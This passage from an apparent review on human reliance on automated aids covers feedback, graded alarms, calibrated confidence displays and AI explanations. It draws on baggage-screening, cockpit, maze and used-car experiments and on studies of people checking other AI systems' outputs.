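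Smaller steps make the estimate steadier but slower to change. If the user moves the estimate only a fiftieth of the way toward each new result, a mistake lowers it from 85% to 83.3%. But when the aid's reliability changes, the estimate takes about 34 cases to get halfway to the new level, instead of about 7. So it makes sense to give recent results extra weight if the aid might have changed. If the interface displays a count, users don't have to rely on memory, but designers should restart the count when the software changes, or old errors will still count against a better aid.

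### How many cases a fair comparison needs

Even with perfect memory, a user needs many cases to tell two similar accuracies apart. Cases that the user and the aid both get right or both get wrong don't help, because they add equally to both scores. With the user at 80% accuracy and the aid at 85%, only one of them is right in just 29 cases out of 100, and in 12 of those it is the user. The table gives the chance that each will be ahead after a given number of cases.

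| Cases | Aid ahead | Tied | User ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 300 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 900 | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

After 20 cases, more than a quarter of such users will have a better record than the aid and may conclude that they don't need it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test at the 5% level, the number of cases required is approximately

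*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *g*²) / *g*²,

where *s* is the share of cases on which exactly one of the two is right and *g* is the gap in accuracy. With *s* = 0.29 and *g* = 0.05, *n* is about 900.

Fewer cases are enough if the user and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on 8 cases in 100 instead of 3, *s* falls to 0.19 and *n* to about 590. A user who has been told that the aid is right 85% of the time also needs fewer cases, about 430, because they only have to estimate their own accuracy.

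Small differences in accuracy between the user and the aid take the most cases to detect, but mistaking which is better also does the least harm when the difference is small. Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect. By the same kind of calculation, Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who were right on about 84% of cases alone and knew their aid was 93% reliable, needed about 75 unaided cases to establish that the aid was better. They judged 100, with feedback on each, so a shortage of feedback can't be the main reason they made poor use of the aid.

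Learning is much slower when signals are rare. It takes about 900 cases that contain a signal to tell whether the aid or the user catches more signals, if one catches 85% and the other 80%. That means 90,000 bags if 1 bag in 100 contains a prohibited item, or 225,000 women in a screening programme that finds four cancers per 1,000 women.

### When users never learn the truth

All these calculations assume that the user eventually finds out the correct answer, but in many jobs this happens only for some cases. For example, a baggage screener who orders a search learns whether the alarm was right, but if the screener lets the bag through, nobody may ever find out what was in it.

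Feedback on searched bags alone gives a distorted picture of the aid. For example, the detector whose alarms were right 57% of the time in Schuler's experiment was right on 68% of all cases. A screener who searched every bag it flagged and no others would see it be right only 57% of the time, because they would not find out about its correct all-clears or its misses. If only 1 bag in 100 contained a signal, the detector would be right on about 2% of the bags they searched, but on 60% of all bags.

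Distrust can also keep users from getting the feedback that would correct it. A user who gets several false alarms early on may start dismissing alarms without checking them. If nobody else investigates, the user won't learn which dismissed alarms were right, so their opinion of the aid will still be based on those first few cases. Participants in Schuler's experiments could recover from a bad start because they saw the result of every trial, whatever they had decided.

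An employer can fill some of these gaps by having someone check a sample of dismissed alarms and all-clears, or by inserting test cases with known answers. Test cases also give users practice with signals they would otherwise almost never see. But if signals are more common in the test cases than on the job, feedback on the test cases should report hits and false alarms separately and leave out predictive values.

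## Showing how confident the aid is in each case

From accuracy figures and feedback, users can learn how often an aid is right over many cases, but not how likely it is to be right about the bag on the screen. Detection software typically scores the strength of the evidence in each image and gives an alarm if the score exceeds a cutoff. If the interface also shows how strong the evidence was, users can tell which answers to doubt.

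The aid with a d′ of 3 from the earlier examples is right on 93.3% of cases. Its evidence on each case implies a probability that its answer is right. This probability is below 90% on about a fifth of cases, which contain about four fifths of the aid's errors. The aid is right on only 74% of these cases, while a user with a d′ of 2 would get 84% of them right alone, if the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

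The user can therefore simply accept the aid's answer when its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise judge the case alone. This rule gives 95.4% correct decisions, compared with 93.3% for always agreeing and 94.9% for the best contingent cutoffs with yes-or-no answers. Weighting both pieces of evidence optimally would give 96.4% but is much harder.

People who have only the aid's answer gain less from seeing how confident it is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, they should accept an answer whether it is 60% or 99% likely to be right, so knowing which doesn't help them. It helps only if some answers are more likely to be wrong than right, if one kind of error is much worse than the other, or if they can check some of the answers.

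### Placing the cutoffs

A designer can make a graded alarm by setting two or more cutoffs for the strength of the aid's evidence. With two cutoffs, the aid reports "signal" above the upper one, "no signal" below the lower one, and "uncertain" in between. Moving the cutoffs farther apart produces fewer firm answers but makes them more accurate, because the aid now reports "uncertain" when the evidence is weak.

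Swanson compared four aids that all had a d′ of 2 and differed only in their cutoffs. The first three columns of the table describe these aids. The fourth shows how often the aid would have been right on its uncertain cases if it had answered them. The last column is for a user who is right on 75% of cases when working alone, accepts every firm answer, and judges the other cases without help.

| Distance between cutoffs | Cases with a firm answer | Firm answers that are right | Withheld answers that would be right | User's correct decisions |
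|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (yes or no) | 100% | 84% | None withheld | 84% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 90% | 59% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 94% | 67% | 87% |
| 2.25 | 47% | 96% | 73% | 85% |

The aid with the most accurate firm answers isn't the best one for this user, because it leaves the user to decide more than half of the cases alone. The aid would have done nearly as well as the user on those cases on average, and better on many of them.

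The aid should withhold an answer only when the user is more likely to be right. If the user is right on a share *p* of cases alone, the best distance between the cutoffs is

distance = 2 × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / d′aid.

This is 1.10 for the user in the table, 0.62 for someone who is right on 65% of cases, and 1.66 for someone who is right on 84%. An aid with cutoffs chosen for experts would therefore give novices no answer on many cases where they need one.

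Swanson tested the four aids on 115 students, including a group that had no aid. The students looked at five random shapes for two seconds and decided whether one was an abnormal cell. Half of the trials included an abnormal cell. The aid's message appeared just before the shapes. Students with an aid did better than those without, but the graded aids were not significantly better than the yes-or-no aid (p = 0.15). Performance also showed no significant trend with the distance between the cutoffs.

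With only 23 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The message for uncertain cases, "Waiting for sample…", may not have helped either, because it sounds more like a delay than a lack of confidence. Swanson also describes an earlier baggage-screening experiment by McCarley, in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a yes-or-no aid but, among graded aids, preferred those that gave firm answers more often.

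### Strong and weak alarms

Graded alarms have a longer history in control rooms and cockpits, where people watch for warnings while doing something else. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them in 1988 under the name "likelihood alarm displays". Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers to decide whether they came from a signal. A simulated monitoring system told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. But Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) report in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the study had only four participants and that the graded display helped only when the workload was high.

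Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and ordered supplies while an aid inspected containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container. One aid gave only alarms, 43% of which were right. The other flagged the same containers but divided its alerts into red alarms (88% right) and amber warnings (29% right).

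Half of the participants had no way to check the alerts. In this half, those with the single kind of alarm responded to about 70% of them. Those with the graded aid responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

The other participants could open a picture that always showed whether the container was faulty. Those with the single kind of alarm checked 92% of alarms. Those with the graded aid checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and accepted the other red alarms without checking. The two groups made about equally few wrong decisions about containers. Whether or not they could check, people with the graded aid completed more orders, probably because they spent less time on alerts.

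*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes a follow-up with 44 students who couldn't check the alerts. The follow-up added an aid with two kinds of warning. Before the main test, the students learned what share of each kind of alert was right. The table shows the alerts for 100 containers.

| Aid | Alert | Number given | Share right | Number participants acted on |
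|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two kinds | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three kinds | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

These response rates imply about 36 wrong decisions per 100 containers with one kind of alert, 23 with two and 19 with three. The researchers found significant differences between all three aids, mainly because there were fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults didn't differ significantly.

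With one kind of alert, the lowest expected number of errors was 30, which people could achieve by ignoring every alarm. With either of the other aids, it was 18. Splitting the warnings into stronger and weaker ones didn't improve on 18 because half of the stronger warnings were right, so accepting them led to as many errors as rejecting them. But it brought participants closer to the best policy, since they almost stopped responding to the weaker warnings.

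So participants may have needed only a yes-or-no aid with a better cutoff. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) tested this by adding a yes-or-no aid that gave an alarm only where the most finely graded aid gave an alarm or a stronger warning. About 69% of its alarms were right. Every participant with this aid followed it consistently, which led to about 18 errors in 100. They did better than participants with any of the other aids and missed the fewest faults, although their aid by itself missed more faults.

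When people have only the aid's answer, a designer who knows how common faults are and how bad each error is can choose the cutoff for them. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would choose a cutoff that misses more faults, since they could be held responsible for any fault their system didn't report. They suggest the aid with three kinds of alert as a compromise. In their experiment, the three-alert aid was significantly better than the original yes-or-no aid, but the two-alert aid was not.

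Grading only the alarms also helps users little when an aid rarely gives one. Swanson describes an experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante in which graded alerts improved decisions with an aid prone to false alarms, but not with one prone to misses. When an aid gives few alarms and misses many signals, most of its alarms are already based on strong evidence, so users instead need to know which all-clears to doubt.

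Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no benefit from graded alerts in a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft. The alert's levels indicated different distances between aircraft, and Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this makes it a likelihood alarm. Knowing that another plane is close doesn't tell a pilot how likely the warning is to be right.

### When users can see the image

Users who can judge each case themselves have more to gain from confidence information, but the evidence that it helps them is weaker. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. One aid gave only the messages "Danger" and "Safe", while another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student used both aids, which were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable depending on the student's group.

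With the yes-or-no aid, students' sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability and was 11% higher than the aid's own at 90% reliability. With the graded aid, students' sensitivity peaked at 80% reliability, and at 90% their average sensitivity (d′) was only 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. The difference between the two kinds of aid was significant at 90% reliability (p = 0.003), but not at 70% or 80%. Zhou concludes that designers should match the type of alarm to the aid's reliability.

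Students must have overruled many of the confident "Danger" and "Safe" messages too, because the uncertain messages alone can't easily explain such a large drop. The 90% reliable aid gave uncertain messages for only 16 images in 100. Someone who tossed a coin for those images and followed every confident message would still have a d′ of about 2.4. Perhaps the uncertain messages made students doubt the aid in general.

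Each reliability group had only six students, so one or two unusual results could also have had a large effect. Zhou excluded one student who was less accurate than the aid because he had supposedly misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But people in these experiments often do worse than the aid, so this was a poor reason to leave him out.

The "Warning" message may also have misled people. Zhou counted it as advice that the bag contained a forbidden item, but only 41% to 44% of warnings were correct, depending on the aid's reliability. A student who treated a warning as a weaker "Danger" and stopped the bag would have been wrong more often than right, unless they also saw something suspicious.

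### Different ways to show the same evidence

In Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments, showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw number didn't noticeably help. Their 2019 paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether clearer formats would help, again with images of blue and orange dots and a 93% reliable aid.

The aid always gave an answer, blue or orange, along with the strength of its evidence. In the first two experiments, the strength appeared as a raw value, a likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong) or a confidence rating. In the third, it appeared in words, either alone or with a visual display.

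The table shows how three of these kinds of information relate for an unbiased aid with a d′ of 3. The last column is for a user with a d′ of 2 who combines the evidence optimally.

| Raw value | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the answer is right | Share of wrong answers the user should overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 95% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 90 | 98.9% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 403 | 99.8% | 2% |

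A user who sees "1.0" has to know that it means 95%, but could read a percentage directly. If participants had struggled mainly with this conversion, a more familiar format should have improved their decisions.

Performance was similar in every format and matched the predictions of some of the least efficient policies. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve decisions dramatically. Participants probably had trouble with the next step, weighing the aid's evidence against their own impression of the dots. No format shows users how reliable that impression is.

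Format can still affect how well people understand evidence. In *Diagnostic information produces better-calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence than likelihood ratios*, 738 people judging forensic evidence were more sensitive to differences in its strength when they saw information about performance and error rates than when they saw likelihood ratios. Judging the strength of an expert's evidence is a different task from combining it with your own evidence, so a format that helps with one may not help with the other.

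Confidence information also didn't help in a more complex task. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had participants choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a task with the help of automated advice. Some also saw the automation's prediction of how likely it was to be right in each case. This didn't improve how accurately they used the advice.

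### Whether the stated confidence is correct

A confidence display is calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers shown with 80% confidence should be correct. The table shows two aids that each give 300 answers, 100 at each of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated aid: right answers | Overconfident aid: right answers |
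|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 52 |
| 80% | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 95 | 80 |

Suppose a user is right on 75% of cases at every confidence level and follows the aid whenever its stated confidence is above 75%. With the calibrated aid, they make 250 correct decisions out of 300, compared with 225 without an aid. With the overconfident aid, they make only 220, because they accept its answers at the 80% level, where they would be right more often deciding for themselves.

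The overconfident aid still ranks its answers correctly, so the designer can fix the display by showing "80%" instead of "95%" and "65%" instead of "80%". The user would then follow the aid only at the highest level and make 230 correct decisions. The designer needs many cases with known answers at each confidence level to find the right labels.

Besides being calibrated, a useful display has to show different levels of confidence in different cases, and some of them must be low enough to change what the user does. The calibrated aid is right on 78% of cases overall, so it would also be calibrated if it showed "78%" every time, but the user would learn only its average accuracy and not which answers to doubt.

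People respond to calibrated confidence, but often by too little. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for a target in simulated radar images. After each image, the aid showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched the true share of targets. With high-quality images, students reported a target on 77% of trials when the aid's confidence was 75%, 52% when it was 50%, and 34% when it was 25%.

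Spain and Bliss describe more frequent false alarms at high confidence as a drawback of the display. With high-quality images, students reported a target on 63% of the empty images when the aid showed 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. But people should be readier to report a target when three quarters of images contain one, and this leads to more false alarms. The averages imply that students were right on about 70% of trials at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would have been right on 75% if they had always reported a target at 75% confidence and never at 25%.

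Even a well-calibrated aid is sometimes confident and wrong, and users are especially likely to accept these errors. In the first example in this section, the aid makes 200 errors in 3,000 cases, 38 of them with at least 90% confidence. A user who follows the 90% rule accepts all 38. They also make the same mistake as the aid on 26 of the less confident cases, so they accept 64 wrong answers in total, compared with 125 if they had yes-or-no answers and used the best contingent cutoffs. But they also reject 74 right answers instead of 29, so the net gain is 16 correct decisions.

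Language models can state their confidence as a number or in words such as "probably". They generate this statement as text, like the rest of the answer, so answers given with "90%" confidence may not be right 90% of the time. A designer can check this by grouping answers by stated confidence and counting how many are right at each level, as in the table above.

Words are harder to calibrate because users may not read them as the designer expects. Suppose a model's answers are right 85% of the time when they include "probably", but a user who is right 75% of the time without the model takes the word to mean 60%. The user will ignore those answers and make ten fewer correct decisions in every 100. A number would prevent this misunderstanding, but results were similar across formats in the dot experiments, which suggests that numbers alone won't bring users close to the best policy.

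### When the aid and the user find the same cases hard

The 90% rule works in the first example because the user is as accurate on the aid's uncertain cases as on the others. But an aid may be uncertain about cluttered or blurred images that people also find hard. In Zhou's experiment, people found the images with uncertain messages harder to search. If the user in the example were right on only 70% of the uncertain cases, the rule would give 92.5% correct decisions, slightly fewer than always agreeing would give.

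To find out when users should follow the aid, a designer can have them judge some cases without it and compare their accuracy with the aid's at each level of the aid's confidence. If the aid is more accurate than users even when its confidence is low, they should normally keep following it.

Low confidence can still show users where to check. In the example, a user who opened every bag for which the aid's confidence was below 90% would check about 21% of bags. If they accepted the aid's other answers, 98.7% of decisions would be correct, compared with 94.7% if they checked the same number of bags at random. Neither figure depends on the user's skill at reading the images, so confidence can be useful even to someone who sees nothing that the aid has missed.

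## Explaining the aid's answers

A screener who sees that the aid is only 60% confident knows to doubt its alarm, but not what to look for in the image. An explanation might help with that. Explanations can cover three things, each of which could correct a different fault in how people decide whether to agree with an aid.

| What the explanation covers | Example for a baggage aid | Fault it could correct |
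|---|---|---|
| Why the aid can make mistakes | Overlapping objects sometimes form the outline of a weapon | Trusting the aid too little after seeing it fail |
| How the aid works | It compares the shape and density of each object with those of known weapons | Not knowing which kinds of bag it is likely to get wrong |
| Why it gave this answer | This object is dense and has a long, straight edge | Being unable to tell whether this answer is right |

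None of these gives the user a better rule for deciding. Someone who understands an aid perfectly can still shift their cutoff too little.

### Why the aid can make mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

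This kind of explanation therefore helps users who underrate a good aid but harms those who already rely too much on a poor one. So a designer might want to show it only to users who have little trust in the aid.

Knowing why an aid errs is more useful if it helps users recognize the cases where errors are likely. The aid described earlier is right on 70% of cluttered bags, which make up a fifth of all bags, and on about 99% of the others. A screener who always agrees with it is right 93.2% of the time. One who learns that overlapping objects cause the aid to err could judge cluttered bags without it and accept its answers on the rest. If the screener is right on 84% of cluttered bags, overall accuracy rises to 96.0%. But clutter makes bags harder for people too, and if the screener is right on only 65% of them, overall accuracy is 92.2%, slightly worse than always agreeing. The explanation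 is a reason to doubt the aid on cluttered bags, but it doesn't show whether the screener would do better.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

Researchers use the term "automation transparency" for displays that help users understand what automation is doing and why. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe a common three-level scheme: the system's basic plan, the reasoning behind its advice, and its confidence in that advice. They tested the second level, the reasoning behind the advice.

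In one experiment, 126 people steered a ship on a simulated radar screen that showed six other ships. One of the six was hostile and was either hunting the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowing it by copying its moves. Participants made between 5 and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behavior. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw the reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

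Participants using the aid were right on 75% of trials, while the aid alone was right on 87%. Those who saw the aid's reasons trusted it more (5.5 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale) but were no more accurate. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, they agreed with it on 74% of trials, compared with 68% for participants who saw no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Those who saw the reasons seem to have read the statement, because they paused longer when it first appeared.

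The statement did indicate how far to trust the highlight, since 13 matching moves out of 15 are stronger evidence than 9. But to use it, participants needed to know roughly how many moves a harmless ship would match by chance. To check the count, they would have had to remember 15 moves by a ship they might not have been watching. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task already took up most of participants' memory. They also point out that participants who picked the right ship named its behavior correctly 93% of the time, with or without the statement, so describing that behavior added little.

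The result surprised the researchers because two reviews and a meta-analysis had found that explaining an aid's reasoning usually improves performance. Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency helped participants use the automation more accurately when choosing uninhabited vehicles, although confidence information did not help them. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar task with advice of high or low reliability. Participants who saw more of the reasoning decided faster and more accurately. Low reliability no longer led them to reject more good advice, but they were still prone to accept bad advice when reliability was high.

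### Agreeing more without spotting more errors

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in an experiment with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant looked at 16 listings with photographs and specifications and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. They also saw an AI system's answer, based on GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

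The researchers varied two features of the display. Half of the participants saw a short written explanation of the AI's answer. Half saw two further assessments alongside the overall answer, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. A quarter had both features and a quarter had neither. The table shows the effect of the explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
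|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| All decisions correct | 62.4% | 65.4% |

In 100 cases, the AI gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. With explanations, participants accepted about 3.5 more of the right answers and corrected about 0.6 fewer of the wrong ones. They made more correct decisions overall because the AI is usually right and they had been rejecting its answers too often. If they had accepted every answer without reading the explanations, they would have been right 75% of the time.

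Without explanations, the d′ for advice, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was 0.27. If explanations left d′ unchanged and only made people more willing to agree, people who accepted 74.6% of the right answers would correct about 35% of the wrong ones. Participants corrected 37.7%, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Explanations may have slightly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the results can be explained without such an improvement.

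The separate assessments had a clearer downside. Participants who saw them accepted more right answers (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but corrected significantly fewer wrong ones (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Participants behaved as if they hadn't seen the assessments when the two conflicted, so the whole change came from listings where the two agreed. On those, participants accepted 80.0% of right answers, up from 70.8%, and corrected 25.0% of wrong ones, down from 37.5%. They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was right on 75% of listings whether its assessments agreed or not. Both assessments came from the same model, so the same mistake could easily appear in both.

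In a working system, agreement between assessments might really be a sign that the answer is right. Users could learn how reliable that sign is if they got feedback, which these participants did not.

Mishra and colleagues think the explanations failed to expose errors because they described how the AI had reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they were studying the model instead of the case.

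### Persuasion and the effort of checking

Many early studies reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. When the AI is much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not it helps them understand the answer.

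Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 crowd workers for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

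The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews, participants got 89% right when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation, and 88% when they saw both. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since participants who saw an explanation did five percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, so participants may have learned to discount its answers.

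Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. If so, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task. This account differs from the view that explanations persuade people.

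They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right on 80% of mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four. In some conditions they also saw the AI's path to its chosen exit, highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

A made-up scoring scheme illustrates the argument. A correct answer earns 100 points, and users lose points for effort. A user who solves a maze alone always gets the right answer, but loses 5 points if the maze is easy and 40 if it is hard. The deduction for tracing the AI's path is 4 points on an easy maze. On a hard maze, it is 8 if the path is highlighted and 30 if it is written out. A user who finds a fault in the path then has to solve the maze. The table gives the average net points per maze.

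| | Accept every answer | Solve every maze | Trace the path, then solve if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80 | 60 | 84 |
| Hard maze, written path | 80 | 60 | 62 |

On easy mazes, the explanation makes no difference because people can solve the maze themselves just as easily. On hard mazes, a highlighted path makes the aid's answer worth checking. When the path is described in writing, checking isn't worth the effort, so people accept every answer, including the wrong ones.

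In the experiments, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes but not on the easiest. The researchers had predicted that it would also help on mazes of medium difficulty, but they found no clear effect there. The written path was no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

By the same arithmetic, explanations may do little to stop people accepting a very good aid's errors. If the AI were right on 95% of hard mazes, people would earn 95 points by accepting every answer but only 90 by tracing every highlighted path. Gegoff and colleagues' participants, who still accepted bad advice from the more reliable automation, may have been making a similar trade-off.

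In the most extreme version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and the 15 people who saw this display never accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect when its path goes through a wall could discard that path and look for another. Designers usually need users to find the mistakes that the software can't detect.

### One explanation to check and one to believe

Users can verify an answer by tracing the highlighted path, without trusting the AI or knowing how it works, because any path to a wrong exit has a gap. Suppose the AI answers 100 hard mazes and is right on 80. A user traces each path, finds no fault in the 80 right ones, and overlooks the gap in 2 of the 20 wrong ones. They accept 82 answers, 98% of them right, and know they need to solve the other 18 mazes themselves.

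For Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, the explanation for each correct option came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote a supporting argument in the same tone and of similar length for each wrong option. Participants therefore saw a tidy argument for the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose such arguments convince a reader of 80% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The AI in the experiment was right on 65% of questions, so in 100 questions the reader would be convinced of 52 right answers and 24.5 wrong ones. Only 68% of the convincing answers would be right, hardly more than the 65% the reader could have assumed without reading any arguments. To do better, the reader would have to work through the logic, which means doing the original task themselves.

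A baggage aid could offer either kind of explanation for the narrow dark shape that might be a knife or a metal pen seen from the side. A caption saying that the object is dense and has a long, straight edge would fit both a knife and a pen. A second X-ray view from another angle would show the screener whether the object is flat like a blade or round like a pen.

### When the person is checking another AI

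People sometimes use an aid to oversee an AI system. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant researched each sentence on the web. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right on 87.7%, and individual raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the assistant was right on only 60.5%.

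The researchers gave separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how each display changed the raters' accuracy on those 280 sentences, compared with raters who had no assistant.

| What raters saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, from 61.5%) |
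| Overall judgment | Better | No clear change |
| Overall judgment and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgments | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. The quotations gave raters facts they would otherwise have had to find themselves, which fits the idea that explanations help by making checking easier. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and conclusions, they did better where the assistant was right and worse where it was wrong. The persuasion account predicts this, so each account seems to describe a different part of the display.

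Raters who saw only search results and quotations did not see the assistant's answer, so they could not copy it. Withholding the answer may have mattered as much as supplying the evidence, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Jain and colleagues then used the assistant's answer when its confidence was high and the majority vote of raters when it was low. With this method, 91.3% of answers were correct when the raters had search results and quotations and 89.3% when they worked alone, compared with 87.7% for the assistant without raters. Some of the gain from the evidence may be due to practice, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again.

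Practice changed the results in a later round. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the search results and quotations no longer helped raters on the low-confidence ones. The full display, with the assistant's conclusions and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate on those sentences. People who have become good at research save less effort when an assistant does it for them, and they can lose more accuracy by deferring to one that is right only about 60% of the time.

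### Several answers with a reason for each

Users who see reasons for more than one answer might compare the answers instead of simply accepting one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

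In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used three candidate answers and a larger set of 3,957 tasks, such as recognizing deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. They put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't just pick its top answer. The majority answer from each task's three raters was right 61.7% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But with the help, accuracy rose from about 76% to 84% on tasks that the model got right by itself, and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

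Raters were especially bad at finding the right answer when the model ranked it second or third. In those cases, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer on a test of deception chose the correct one, and 16% did on a test about values. Random picks from the list would have been correct at least a third of the time. Since raters couldn't see the ranking, something in the top-ranked answer or its rationale must have led them to choose it, just as it led the model to rank it first.

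These two studies are weaker evidence about explanations than the used-car experiment, where everyone saw the AI's answer and only some saw an explanation. In these two studies, the comparison groups saw neither, so either the answers or the explanations could have caused the change. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so the groups of raters may have differed in other ways. On one fact-checking test, accuracy fell by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the assistant wrote its candidates without searching the web.

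### Whether the experiments were fair to explanations

Explanations may often have failed to help in studies because they were poor, or because no explanation could have helped with the chosen tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested the first possibility in the review tasks by showing a separate group of participants phrases that one of the researchers had picked out, instead of those the software had highlighted. This group rated the explanations as more useful but was not significantly more accurate, which suggests that poor quality wasn't the main problem, at least on these tasks.

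The complaint about tasks is stronger. Participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so even a perfect explanation could have saved them little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same point about reading-comprehension questions, where checking the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question. The used-car explanations drew only on photographs and specifications that participants could already see. Recent sale prices of similar cars would have given them something to check the answer against.

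But researchers could use this defense to excuse any failure if they decide only afterwards that an explanation was too hard to check. To test it fairly, they would first have to measure how long people take to do the task and to check the explanation, then predict from those times where the explanation will help. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and their prediction about medium mazes failed, which shows that the theory can be wrong about where the benefit begins.

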